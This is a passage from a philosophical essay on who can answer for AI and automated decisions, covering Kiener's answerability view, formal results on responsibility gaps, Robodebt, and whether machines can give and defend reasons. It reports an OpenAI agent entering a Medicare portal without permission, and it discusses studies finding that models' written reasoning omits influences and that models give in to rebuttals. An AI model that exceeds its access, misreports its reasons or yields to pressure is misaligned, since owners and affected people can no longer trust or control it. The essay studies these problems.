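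The inference from Gardner is less secure than the example. Gardner was writing about reasons that a person fails to conform to, and a driver who took every precaution arguably conformed fully to his obligation. Kiener agrees that he did in one sense, but thinks he fell short in another, because the precautions did not achieve their aim. Someone who rejects that second sense could say that the driver owes the parents only sympathy and information. But a passenger who saw the accident owes them that much too, and she could truthfully add that it wasn't her doing. The driver can't, and the parents would be right to expect something from him that they don't expect from her.

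### Too many people to ask

Suppose instead that software was driving the lorry. Engineers wrote the software, testers checked it, compliance officers compared it with the safety rules, designers decided which warnings the user would see, and the user switched it on. None of them did what the driver did, so it may seem that nobody can answer for the software's decision.

Kiener replies that contributing to a harm is enough to make someone answerable for it. In one of his cases, Carol has written software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Following the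 philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for each person as more people share it. A tiny contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but doesn't remove it. He exempts only people whose contribution never took effect. Suppose Carol had instead built a faulty backup system that would have crashed the car, but Dan's settings crashed it first. She could then truthfully say that she didn't cause the crash.

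The second condition excludes very few of these people, since everyone who builds or uses such a system has some obligation to guard against accidents. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", which is that when many officials contribute to a government's decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces either to this problem or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible.

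Kiener argues that this abundance creates a dilemma, because in practice nobody can question everyone who contributed, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust to them. The objection to picking out a few is much more convincing about punishment than about questioning. It would be unfair to fine Carol alone for a crash that thirty people helped to cause. But an inquiry that calls only the ten who know most does them no injustice. Kiener himself allows that it may be appropriate to approach the people with the most responsibility first.

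A worse difficulty is that the people in the crowd may be unable to explain a particular decision. After a crash, Carol can explain the software and Dan the tyres, and the family may need little more than this and some assurance that people took care. But a woman whose benefit claim was refused by a machine wants to know why it refused her in particular. Even if thirty people each told her honestly what they contributed to the system, she might still not find out.

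### Volunteering to answer

When many people are involved in a machine's decision, one of them could agree to answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens want a military commander to accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Kiener (2022) objects in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* that nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to take the blame. If the commander deployed the weapon recklessly, she deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it. If she did nothing wrong, her agreement doesn't make her deserve it, just as declaring yourself hateful doesn't make it fitting for people to hate you.

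Instead, the commander might accept strict criminal liability, which doesn't require fault. But the law mostly limits strict liability to minor offences that carry little stigma, and she would risk conviction for killing innocent people. Letting her choose case by case whether to accept it would be fairer to her, but then she could decline, and the gap would remain.

Kiener proposes that people can take on answerability instead, before or after the harm. Just as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it, a suitably placed person can make herself answerable by declaring that she is. A natural objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener's later idea of strict answerability helps answer this, because the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others. Her declaration only gives people permission to direct their questions to her,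 so singling her out is no longer unjust.

That seems right about fairness to the volunteer. But a claimant also needs someone who can find out why the machine refused her and can reverse the refusal, and a declaration doesn't give anyone the ability to do either. An organisation may well put forward whoever explains things most smoothly. If nobody volunteers, the claimant has no one to ask, which is a good reason to attach the duty to an office, as the British convention does with ministers.

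### Decisions that harm nobody

Kiener's conditions concern harm, but people want explanations for many decisions that harm nobody. Suppose the machine refuses a claimant who doesn't qualify. One could say that she is harmed because she has less money than she hoped for. This would satisfy the first condition but not the second, because the agency has no obligation to guard against correct refusals, which are part of its job. The same is true of a life sentence that a machine chose correctly.

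Kiener presents his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so he can allow that people are answerable for harmless decisions on some other ground. He also notes that we often demand answers to find out whether people met their obligations. That gives the claimant at least a right to ask, because she cannot know that the refusal was correct until somebody explains it. But if an independent tribunal has already satisfied her that it was correct, the harm-based account gives her no claim to a further answer. Someone who thinks the agency still owes her one has to appeal to its power over her income, which it exercises in good decisions as well as bad ones.

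### Who could have prevented it?

Logicians have studied the problem of many hands using a narrower notion of responsibility, under which you are responsible for an outcome only if you could have prevented it on your own. Naumov and Tao (2025) proved a result about this version of the problem in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*.

They represent a procedure for reaching a yes-or-no decision as a tree. At each branching point, the members of a group choose simultaneously, and their combined choices determine the next point. Every path ends in Yes or No. Under perfect information, everyone knows which point the process has reached.

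- A member is *responsible* for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, she had a strategy that guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did.
- A procedure is *gap-free* if there is at least one responsible member for every possible ending.
- A member is a *dictator* at a point if she can guarantee Yes from there and can also guarantee No.
- A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path from start to finish passes through a point at which somebody is a dictator.

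The set *win*ₐ(Yes) contains the points from which member *a* can guarantee Yes. So *a* is responsible for a Yes if the path to it went through a point in *win*ₐ(No), and she is a dictator at any point in both sets. The theorem is that, under perfect information, a procedure is gap-free if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

One of their examples is a tiny version of the United States Senate, with two senators and a Vice President who breaks ties. A benefit office could use the same procedure, with two assessors voting at the same time on whether to grant a claim and their supervisor deciding if they disagree.

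| Votes | Result | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Both grant | Granted | Nobody |
| One grants, one refuses | Whatever the supervisor decides | The supervisor |
| Both refuse | Refused | Nobody |

When both assessors refuse, neither could have guaranteed a grant. If the first had voted to grant, the claim would have gone to the supervisor, who might have refused it. The supervisor wasn't responsible either, because she never had the chance to decide. The office can close the gap by sending her every claim, including those on which the assessors agree. Every path then has a dictator, the supervisor, who is responsible for every result because she could always have chosen the other one.

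The dictator need not be the same person each time or use the power. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a matter himself or pass it to a committee. He remains responsible for whatever the committee decides, because he could have settled the matter either way at the start. The head of an agency who could decide any claim but passes them all to a machine is in the same position. This suggests that she can be responsible for the machine's decisions, though in a thin sense, since she may never have heard of the claimant.

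Kiener would judge the two assessors who both refuse differently. If the refusal was wrong, both are answerable, because each contributed to a harm it was his job to guard against. The same refusal is therefore a responsibility gap by the other definition and an abundance of responsibility by Kiener's. Kiener's verdict is more useful to the claimant, because each assessor can tell her why he voted against her.

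The theorem is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it applies only when someone must be responsible for *both* outcomes. An office that worries mainly about wrong refusals could let either assessor grant a claim alone. A refusal would then need both votes, so each assessor could have prevented it. Neither would be a dictator, because neither could guarantee a refusal. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe two factories in this position, whose waste kills the fish in a river only if both dump it. Both factories are responsible, but each can blame the other, a danger they call diffusion of responsibility.

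They also show that having people decide in turn doesn't always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row is spared only if a clemency board and the governor both agree, and the board decides first. If the board turns down an innocent man, the governor can no longer save him. But the board couldn't have guaranteed his life either, because the governor might have refused. On this definition, nobody is responsible for his execution. Most people would blame the board, which suggests that responsibility shouldn't require the power to guarantee a result.

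The equivalence no longer holds when information is imperfect. Naumov and Tao imagine Alice holding two straws while Bob picks the short one. He could have avoided it by picking the other straw, but he had no way of knowing which was which, so Naumov and Tao require that a responsible person also know how to prevent the outcome. Similarly, an official who signs a machine's recommendations can guarantee a grant or a refusal, but if he can't tell when the machine is wrong, he doesn't know how to guarantee the right decision.

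When nobody is responsible for an outcome, somebody may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible, but if the chair assigned nobody, the chair is responsible for the fact that no one is. They call this second-order responsibility and prove that if each of *n* people acts once, in a fixed order, then somebody is responsible for any bad outcome at one of the first *n* levels. An executive who buys a decision system and puts nobody in charge of its refusals is responsible at least in the second-order sense.

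### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, partly automated the search for people the government had overpaid in benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held only annual totals. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply further evidence, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the recipient's earnings for each fortnight. A student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she was on benefits. The system would have treated her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight and under-reported her income. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

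Matthias's responsibility gap cannot explain what went wrong, because the system did not learn from data and anyone could have checked its arithmetic. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. From 2017, members of an appeal tribunal ruled against individual debts. The department didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view and the scheme continued. People could challenge their own debts, but for years no forum could make anybody answer for the scheme as a whole. The government abandoned the method in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people.

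Proper questioning came after a change of government, when a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard evidence in 2022 and 2023 from two former prime ministers, other ministers, heads of departments, government lawyers and junior staff. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the law needed changing. Morrison rejected the finding. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible in 2019, told the commission that he had defended the scheme in public despite private doubts because cabinet ministers have to. In answering for the scheme as the convention requires, he told the public something other than what he thought.

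The sanctions were much lighter than the questioning. The commission referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter of its report. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those who still worked there received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but those who had left, including two former heads of the department that ran the scheme, could not be penalised in this way. No minister resigned over the scheme while it was running. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. The largest payments came from public funds, as the government refunded or cancelled the debts and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

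Robodebt supports Kiener's claim that many people can answer for an automated system, but it also shows that this helps little if they answer years later. Someone who received a debt notice in 2016 could learn by 2023 how the scheme came about, but she had needed an official to look at her payslips before the notice went out. Whoever designed the process without that step seems a good example of someone with second-order responsibility.

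### OpenAI and the Medicare files

In June 2026 an agent run by the American company OpenAI was researching public medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the agent used an unreleased model that the company was evaluating, and it opened non-public statistics on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August and notified the government on 10 September by e-mailing a public address. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

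OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, faced a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, who runs the company, declined to appear. Kwon began with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, when asked why the company had waited, he said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Asked why nobody had gone to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. He accepted that neither reason was good enough. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the company now notifies those affected even before it understands an incident, and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

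Kwon answered for the delay in the full sense. He gave the company's reasons, let the committee challenge them, withdrew them and apologised. He could say much less about the break-in itself. He called it accidental and described better monitoring, but gave no reasons for the agent's choice to enter the portal. This may be nearly enough for a break-in, since Australians mostly needed to know what the agent had taken, whether it could happen again and why nobody had told them. It would not be enough for a claimant whose benefit the agent had refused.

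The case also casts doubt on the harm condition. It is hard to name anyone who was worse off because the agent read some general statistics, yet nobody at the hearing seems to have doubted that OpenAI had to answer for it. Entering a system without permission wrongs its owner even if it does no damage, so Kiener would need to count such wrongs alongside harms.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that legislation planned for 2027 will require companies to disclose such incidents and allow a new regulator to impose significant penalties. The government will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*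 reports that the offence would apply when a model does harmful things and the company that developed it took no reasonable steps to prevent them. This avoids the main obstacle to using vicarious liability, because the wrong would be the company's own failure and no court would have to find that the machine had committed one.

None of this is likely to affect OpenAI over the June incident. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law, the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the company is not expected to face consequences. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public has still not seen the official account of what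 went wrong.

Mandatory reporting may matter more than the penalties. Kwon agreed with the committee that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail. Parliament could question the company only because OpenAI had chosen to tell the government, and OpenAI also chose which executive to send.

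## The view that machines could answer for themselves

Jason Kwon could tell the committee in Sydney why OpenAI had been slow to report the break-in, but not why its agent had entered the Medicare portal. If the committee had asked the agent, it would very probably have received a fluent reply. The question is whether that reply would have been an answer.

If answering for a decision means giving the reasons behind it and then defending it, revising it or apologising for it, a machine would need four things:

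1. Reasons that actually produced the decision, and that the machine can report.
2. The ability to weigh a challenge, and to change course if the challenge is a good one.
3. Enough continuity to be the same party when someone questions it later.
4. Something that other people's response can affect.

None of the listed conditions mentions being human, so whether machines could meet them depends partly on what machines can do and partly on how strictly one reads each condition.

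### Agents without a human mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require much less of a moral agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count that agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has mental states. They compare such a machine with a rescue dog, which does good when it finds a missing child, though the dog may only be playing a game.

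They hold that a machine can be accountable without being responsible. It is accountable if it is the source of harm and people can properly correct it, and they suggest modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup. This lets engineers deal with a dangerous system before anyone settles who was at fault. But even a badly trained guard dog could be accountable in this sense. This kind of accountability doesn't help the woman whose benefit a machine refused, because it doesn't require the machine to be able to discuss her file.

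The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), starts from companies, states and other organised groups, which are agents that explain themselves although they have no human mind of their own. He thinks that an agent needs beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, and that its "hardware" can be biological, electronic or social. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987. An inquiry found the company's safety procedures terrible, yet no individual bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. List argues that holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap.

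A company's decisions are not always its members' decisions, because a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose an agency may stop someone's benefit for missing an interview only if she was fit to attend, received the letter in time and had no other good reason to stay away. Three assessors vote on each ground separately, and the benefit stops if every ground wins a majority. If each assessor rejects a different ground, every ground passes by two votes to one, and the benefit stops even though no assessor thinks it should.

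| | Fit to attend | Letter in time | No other good reason | Stop the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second assessor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third assessor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panel stops the benefit even though all three assessors think it should continue. No assessor can defend the result as his own judgment, but the panel can truthfully report the three findings that produced it. List cites formal results showing that this is a general problem. For a group's views to fit together rationally, its view on a question cannot always depend only on its members' views on that question.

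He then extends the argument to AI. He thinks a sufficiently autonomous system is a new agent, and like Sparrow he compares its designers to the parents of adult children. According to Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), List requires three things of a responsible agent. It must be able to make moral judgments about its options and act on them, get the information it needs for this, and control which option it takes. A company can meet the first requirement through a compliance department or an ethics committee, and List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet it in some other way.

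The analogy is weakest for the compliance department, because that department consists of people. When the claimant complains to the panel, an assessor can see that she is right about the letter and change his vote. A group can answer for itself because its members can, whereas a machine working alone would need that ability itself. List has shown that reasons can belong to a system and not to any person inside it, but not that a system without people can listen to a complaint.

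His practical proposal doesn't depend on settling this. As *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* describes it, regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral or someone has agreed to take over the liability. The comment objects that the first option demands too much, because designing moral AI is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability relies on claims about group responsibility that also need to be justified.

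### Reasons that produced the decision

The philosopher Daniel Tigard has suggested a modest standard he calls technological answerability, which a system meets if it can recognise a demand for an answer and respond accordingly. A streaming service might, for example, tell a viewer whether it recommended a programme because of her viewing history or because a studio paid to promote it. Fabio Tollon, another philosopher, sees some use in such answers but worries that companies would write soothing ones that hide what their systems are doing.

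Researchers can partly measure whether a language model's stated reasoning reports what influenced its answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, so an experimenter can plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

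Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found the problem without planting anything. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, and separately whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models tended to answer yes to both questions or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 0.04% when it reasoned at length first.

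A test by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) is the closest to the benefit office case. They gave models a realistic description of an employer and job applications that differed only in details signalling the applicant's race or sex. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had affected the decision, so a rejected applicant who read it would have found nothing to object to.

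Written reasoning is more reliable when a model cannot reach its result without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2025 that when a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it. Written reasoning is therefore much more useful for checking a difficult calculation of someone's income than for detecting the influence of a postcode or a second nationality, which can tip a decision without any working.

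A letter that a machine writes after the decision may be even less reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total, and another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, instead of the process they had traced.

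Companies have since released newer models, so an agency cannot use these percentages to predict how a system it buys today would perform. It would have to repeat the tests on that system, using the kinds of facts that might improperly influence the agency's decisions.

### How well people report theirs

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known evidence about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

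They also reported an experiment that is closer to official work. Students read a woman's job application, and the researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The students were poor at saying which facts had influenced their judgments of her, except their judgments of her intelligence. Their reports closely matched the guesses of other people who had only heard the facts described. The students seem to have worked out what would plausibly influence someone rather than observed what had influenced them.

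People will even give reasons for choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. In a later study, Hall and colleagues (2012) asked people for their opinions on moral statements, then secretly reversed some of the statements. They found that 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

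Psychologists call this choice blindness, and language models show something like it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it.

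The 25% for Claude and the figures for people can't show which is more honest, because the tasks have little in common and the experimenters chose situations in which they expected misreports. A benefit official with a medical report in front of him may know his reasons much better than a shopper looking at identical stockings. However, Mandeep Dhami (2003) observed bail hearings in two London courts and found that a simple rule predicted most decisions. The rule depended mainly on whether the prosecution, the police or an earlier court had opposed bail, although magistrates are supposed to weigh far more.

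The evidence on humans supports Vallor and Vierkant's point that people must often answer for decisions whose causes they don't know. So misreporting the causes of its decisions cannot by itself disqualify a machine from answering for them.

But people who misreport their reason for a decision may still act on the reported reason later. Suppose the official refuses the claimant because her manner irritated him, but tells her it was because a medical report shows that she can cook. If he accepts the report as his ground, he has to reconsider once she shows that it is out of date, and the next claimant with a similar report can demand the same treatment. A machine could meet the first condition in this weaker form if the reasons in its letters constrained its later decisions, and an agency could check this by comparing the letters with those decisions.

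Investigators can also test machines in a way they can't test people. They can submit the same file a thousand times and change only the nationality, whereas an official who sees a file twice may remember it. The test is very useful because a single model that decides every claim in the country will repeat any hidden bias everywhere. But it is a way of finding out about the machine, and it would work just as well if the machine could not give reasons.

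### Weighing an objection

Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) uses contemporary theories of responsibility to show how people might hold AI systems responsible. His case rests on there being several kinds of human responsibility, and he draws on Shoemaker, who separates attributability, answerability and accountability. As Gogoshin explains the argument, a machine without the regard for other people that one kind requires might still be responsible in another way if it had the feature needed for that kind.

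Tollon argues that machines fail in all of the same three senses. They care about nothing, so they have no character that could deserve disdain. They cannot weigh interests, so they cannot show a lack of regard for anybody's interests. Nor are they answerable, he argues, because a machine can at most give a technical explanation of its behaviour, and people have to supply any justification. He concludes that we should take Strawson's objective attitude towards machines, as we do towards small children.

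This is persuasive about the diagnostic tools Tollon discusses, which produce a result and cannot consider a reply. It is less persuasive about a system that reads the claimant's letter, finds that she is right about an exception to the rules, and grants her claim. If Tollon replied that the system only imitates weighing her objection, much as Ebrahimi Afrouzi says a machine's verdict has no rationale, he would need to explain what the imitation leaves out. It can't simply be the effect on the outcome, since her good objection changed the decision.

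A fairer test is whether the system responds differently to good objections and bad ones. Aaron Fanous and colleagues ran a similar test in *SycEval* (2025), using mathematical and medical questions and three leading models of the time. They challenged each answer with a rebuttal, and the models changed their answers in about 58% of cases. The models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15%.

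If a benefits machine behaved like that, it would revise its decisions without reliably weighing the objections. Persistent claimants would win more often than they should, and people who accepted the first decision would lose out. Officials can also give in to the most insistent claimants. The result is evidence against those models and suggests how an agency could test a better one, but it does not show that machines cannot weigh an objection.

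Passing any such test would not resolve the objection that Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) raise in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. They argue that robots cannot be morally responsible because, as products of engineering, they cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires. On this view, even a machine that weighed every objection perfectly would be applying standards that somebody else had given it.

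Gogoshin replies that people are programmed too. Parents and neighbours use rewards and scolding to make children follow moral rules long before the children understand them, and many adults may never get much further. She also cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who argued that someone whose character makes her incapable of cruelty can still deserve praise for being kind. The source of a decider's standards does seem less important to the claimant than whether she can argue with them. The source matters more if the agency has built the machine so that no argument could change its position on some point. An official under similar orders could at least tell her he thought the orders were wrong, or resign.

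### The same party at the appeal

The claimant's appeal may take a year, by which time the company may have retrained or replaced the model that refused her. *What is it like to be a Judge* calls this the versioning problem. The paper argues that an obligation needs someone who persists to owe it, and that an AI system has nothing like the continuous conscience a human judge forms over decades. It gives an example from English legal history. When one person held land for another's benefit, the Court of Chancery made the holder personally answerable because it was concerned with his conscience and not his office.

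The historical example is less helpful than it looks. Companies now act as trustees, and courts hold a trust company to its duties long after everyone who accepted the trust has left. Appeals don't usually need the original judge either, because other judges hear them using the written reasons and the record. An appeal can go ahead even if the first judge has died. If a machine leaves a full record, a tribunal could still correct its refusal after the machine has been replaced.

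Continuity matters more when the claimant wants the decider itself to reconsider, admit a mistake or do better next time. A company could keep the old model so that this remains possible, and Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. An archived model could reread the file while in the same state as on the day of the refusal. But many models give varying answers to the same question, so investigators would have to ask it many times.

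But the archived model no longer decides claims, so correcting it would protect nobody. The model now in use can improve, but it isn't the one that refused her claim. When an official makes a mistake, he can learn from it himself, which is a large part of why it is worth confronting him. An agency could train the new model on the old one's mistakes, but then it is the agency that connects the refusal to the improvement.

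It is also hard to say which machine refused the claimant. The same model may be deciding thousands of claims at once in separate sessions that share no information. One could treat the whole decision system as the answerable party, since it survives changes of model as a bank survives changes of staff. She would then have something lasting to complain to. But that lasting thing would be an office that people maintain, so her answer would come from the agency rather than the machine.

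### Something a response can change

Tollon uses the example of a phone that breaks down while you are buying shoes to explain why anger at a machine is out of place. It makes sense to be frustrated, but not to want revenge on the phone. When you are angry at a person, you demand that he recognise what he has done to you, and a machine cannot do this because it cannot take up anyone else's point of view. Vallor and Vierkant raise a version of the same worry when they describe a vulnerability gap.

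Gogoshin thinks that our practices require much less. When people blame or praise each other, they cannot see anyone's motives, so they respond to conduct. Over time this trains people to follow moral rules, often to avoid embarrassment more than for the reasons behind the rules. She concludes that responsibility, as people practise it, requires only the capacity to follow moral rules reliably. If engineers could build robots with that capacity, the robots would be responsible agents. They would not need to feel bad when blamed, because they could learn from negative reactions in another way or follow the rules from the start.

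She is right that we can't verify motives, but our practices may still require them. A woman may forgive her brother because he seems sorry, then take back her forgiveness when she reads a message in which he laughs about his apology, even though his behaviour towards her has been faultless. She can only go by appearances, but she uses them to find out whether he is sorry.

Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilt or be forgiven, and that blaming them could create a "blame vacuum" in which people look for scapegoats. She points out that we often get no satisfaction from people either, for example when someone has a serious mental disorder or an addiction. She proposes institutions that help repair the harm when the wrongdoer cannot. This would be good for victims, but someone other than the wrongdoer would be answering for the harm.

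Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible in the sense of deserving blame, and asks whether this matters. She argues that blame is supposed to achieve cooperation, better behaviour and the repair of harm, and that there may be better ways to achieve them. She borrows the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota, which once punished workers for faults on the assembly line, so they hid small problems until these became big ones. Toyota later treated reports of faults as useful information and looked for causes in the system, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller tells a similar story about air traffic control.

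The two success stories suggest that people may give a better account of their mistakes when nobody will punish them, though two cases can't show that blame is generally useless. Toyota still needed its workers to say what had gone wrong and why. A benefits agency could treat its machine the same way, in which case the machine would need to report its mistakes accurately but would not need to fear anything.

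How much the fourth condition demands therefore depends on what the claimant wants. If her objection leads the machine to restore her benefit, her response has affected what matters most to her, whether or not the machine felt anything. If she wants an apology, she may be glad to have the mistake acknowledged in writing, but an apology usually also expresses regret, and that part of the letter is false if the machine regrets nothing.

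### Punishing a machine, or paying it

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue that when a crime cannot be traced to a culpable person, convicting the AI system itself would not be absurd. The law already convicts companies, which have no feelings, and a conviction could acknowledge the wrong done to the victim and make developers more careful. Abbott and Sarch still advise against it, because it would require large changes to the law and might encourage demands for AI rights. They prefer more modest changes, such as requiring a designated person to be responsible for each such system.

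Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, mainly to protect people. If an AI system has goals of its own and its owners can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, the two sides may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. If they can trade, each expects to gain from later deals and would lose those gains by attacking. A system that valued its property would also have a reason to keep its promises, since a court could make it pay for breaking them.

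This answers the fourth condition better than sending shocks through a robot's sensors, because it requires only that the system have goals that money can serve. It therefore works badly for a machine that has no use for money beyond the work its owner gives it. A machine that decides benefits claims would get its money from the agency, so if a court ordered it to compensate the claimant, taxpayers would pay. The officials who bought the machine might then be able to argue that it was the proper defendant.

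Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that legal personality for machines could shield people from liability in this way. The European Parliament had asked that year for a study of "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not take up the idea. Shipowners have long used a similar arrangement, putting each vessel into a separate company that owns little else. A legislature could require machines to carry insurance. The claimant would then get her money, but no more of an explanation than the injured cyclist gets from an employer's insurer.

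## The view that the quality of decisions matters more than who answers for them

If having someone answer for decisions is only a means to good decisions, an agency may give it up when it finds something that works better. Suppose a machine wrongly refused fewer people than officials do, and insurance compensated those it did wrongly refuse. Many of us would want the agency to use the machine even if nobody could explain its refusals.

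### Judging a judge by its opinions

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, applies this thought to courts. He names his test after John Henry, a railway worker in American folklore who beat a steam drill at making holes in rock. The railway only needed a drill as good as its average worker, and Volokh thinks a court only needs a program as good as its average judge. In his test, the program and several human judges write opinions in the same cases. Experts, perhaps retired judges, then read the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program persuades them at least as often as the average judge does, Volokh considers it good enough to decide cases.

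Volokh tests whether opinions persuade rather than whether they are correct, because experts often disagree about which result is correct. A reader who is persuaded by an opinion, and doesn't just admire its skill, believes that its result is right. The program could also use this standard to decide cases, by drafting the best opinion it can for each possible result and issuing the one most likely to persuade. To test findings of fact, Volokh would instead show the contestants recorded testimony from cases in which the testers already know who was lying.

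A court could start by having the program draft opinions for a judge, much as a junior lawyer drafts for a partner who checks every page. Once partners find they rarely change anything, they promote the junior and stop checking. Volokh describes this as a move from retail to wholesale evaluation. He values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as "means to an end", which is fair, sound and affordable results. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes a lecture in which he said it would be hard to justify preferring judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

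Tasioulas would reply that people also have reason to care how a court reaches its result, but Volokh's test has a problem even for someone who cares only about results. A program that looks for the most persuasive opinion will find good arguments, but also arguments that exploit its readers' weaknesses. Volokh trusts retired judges to tell the difference because they have spent decades resisting lawyers' tricks, but in court they had an opposing lawyer to point the tricks out. The contest would be fairer if the experts also read the best opinion for the opposite result before they voted. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, expects judges to use AI to make their opinions more persuasive, and the public to become more cynical to avoid being fooled. A persuasive opinion would then be weaker evidence of a good decision.

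Volokh allows some exceptions. A council of humans could review the most divisive constitutional cases, and if the public refused to accept machine judges, that might be reason enough not to have them. He also worries that hackers could corrupt many judgments by altering one program.

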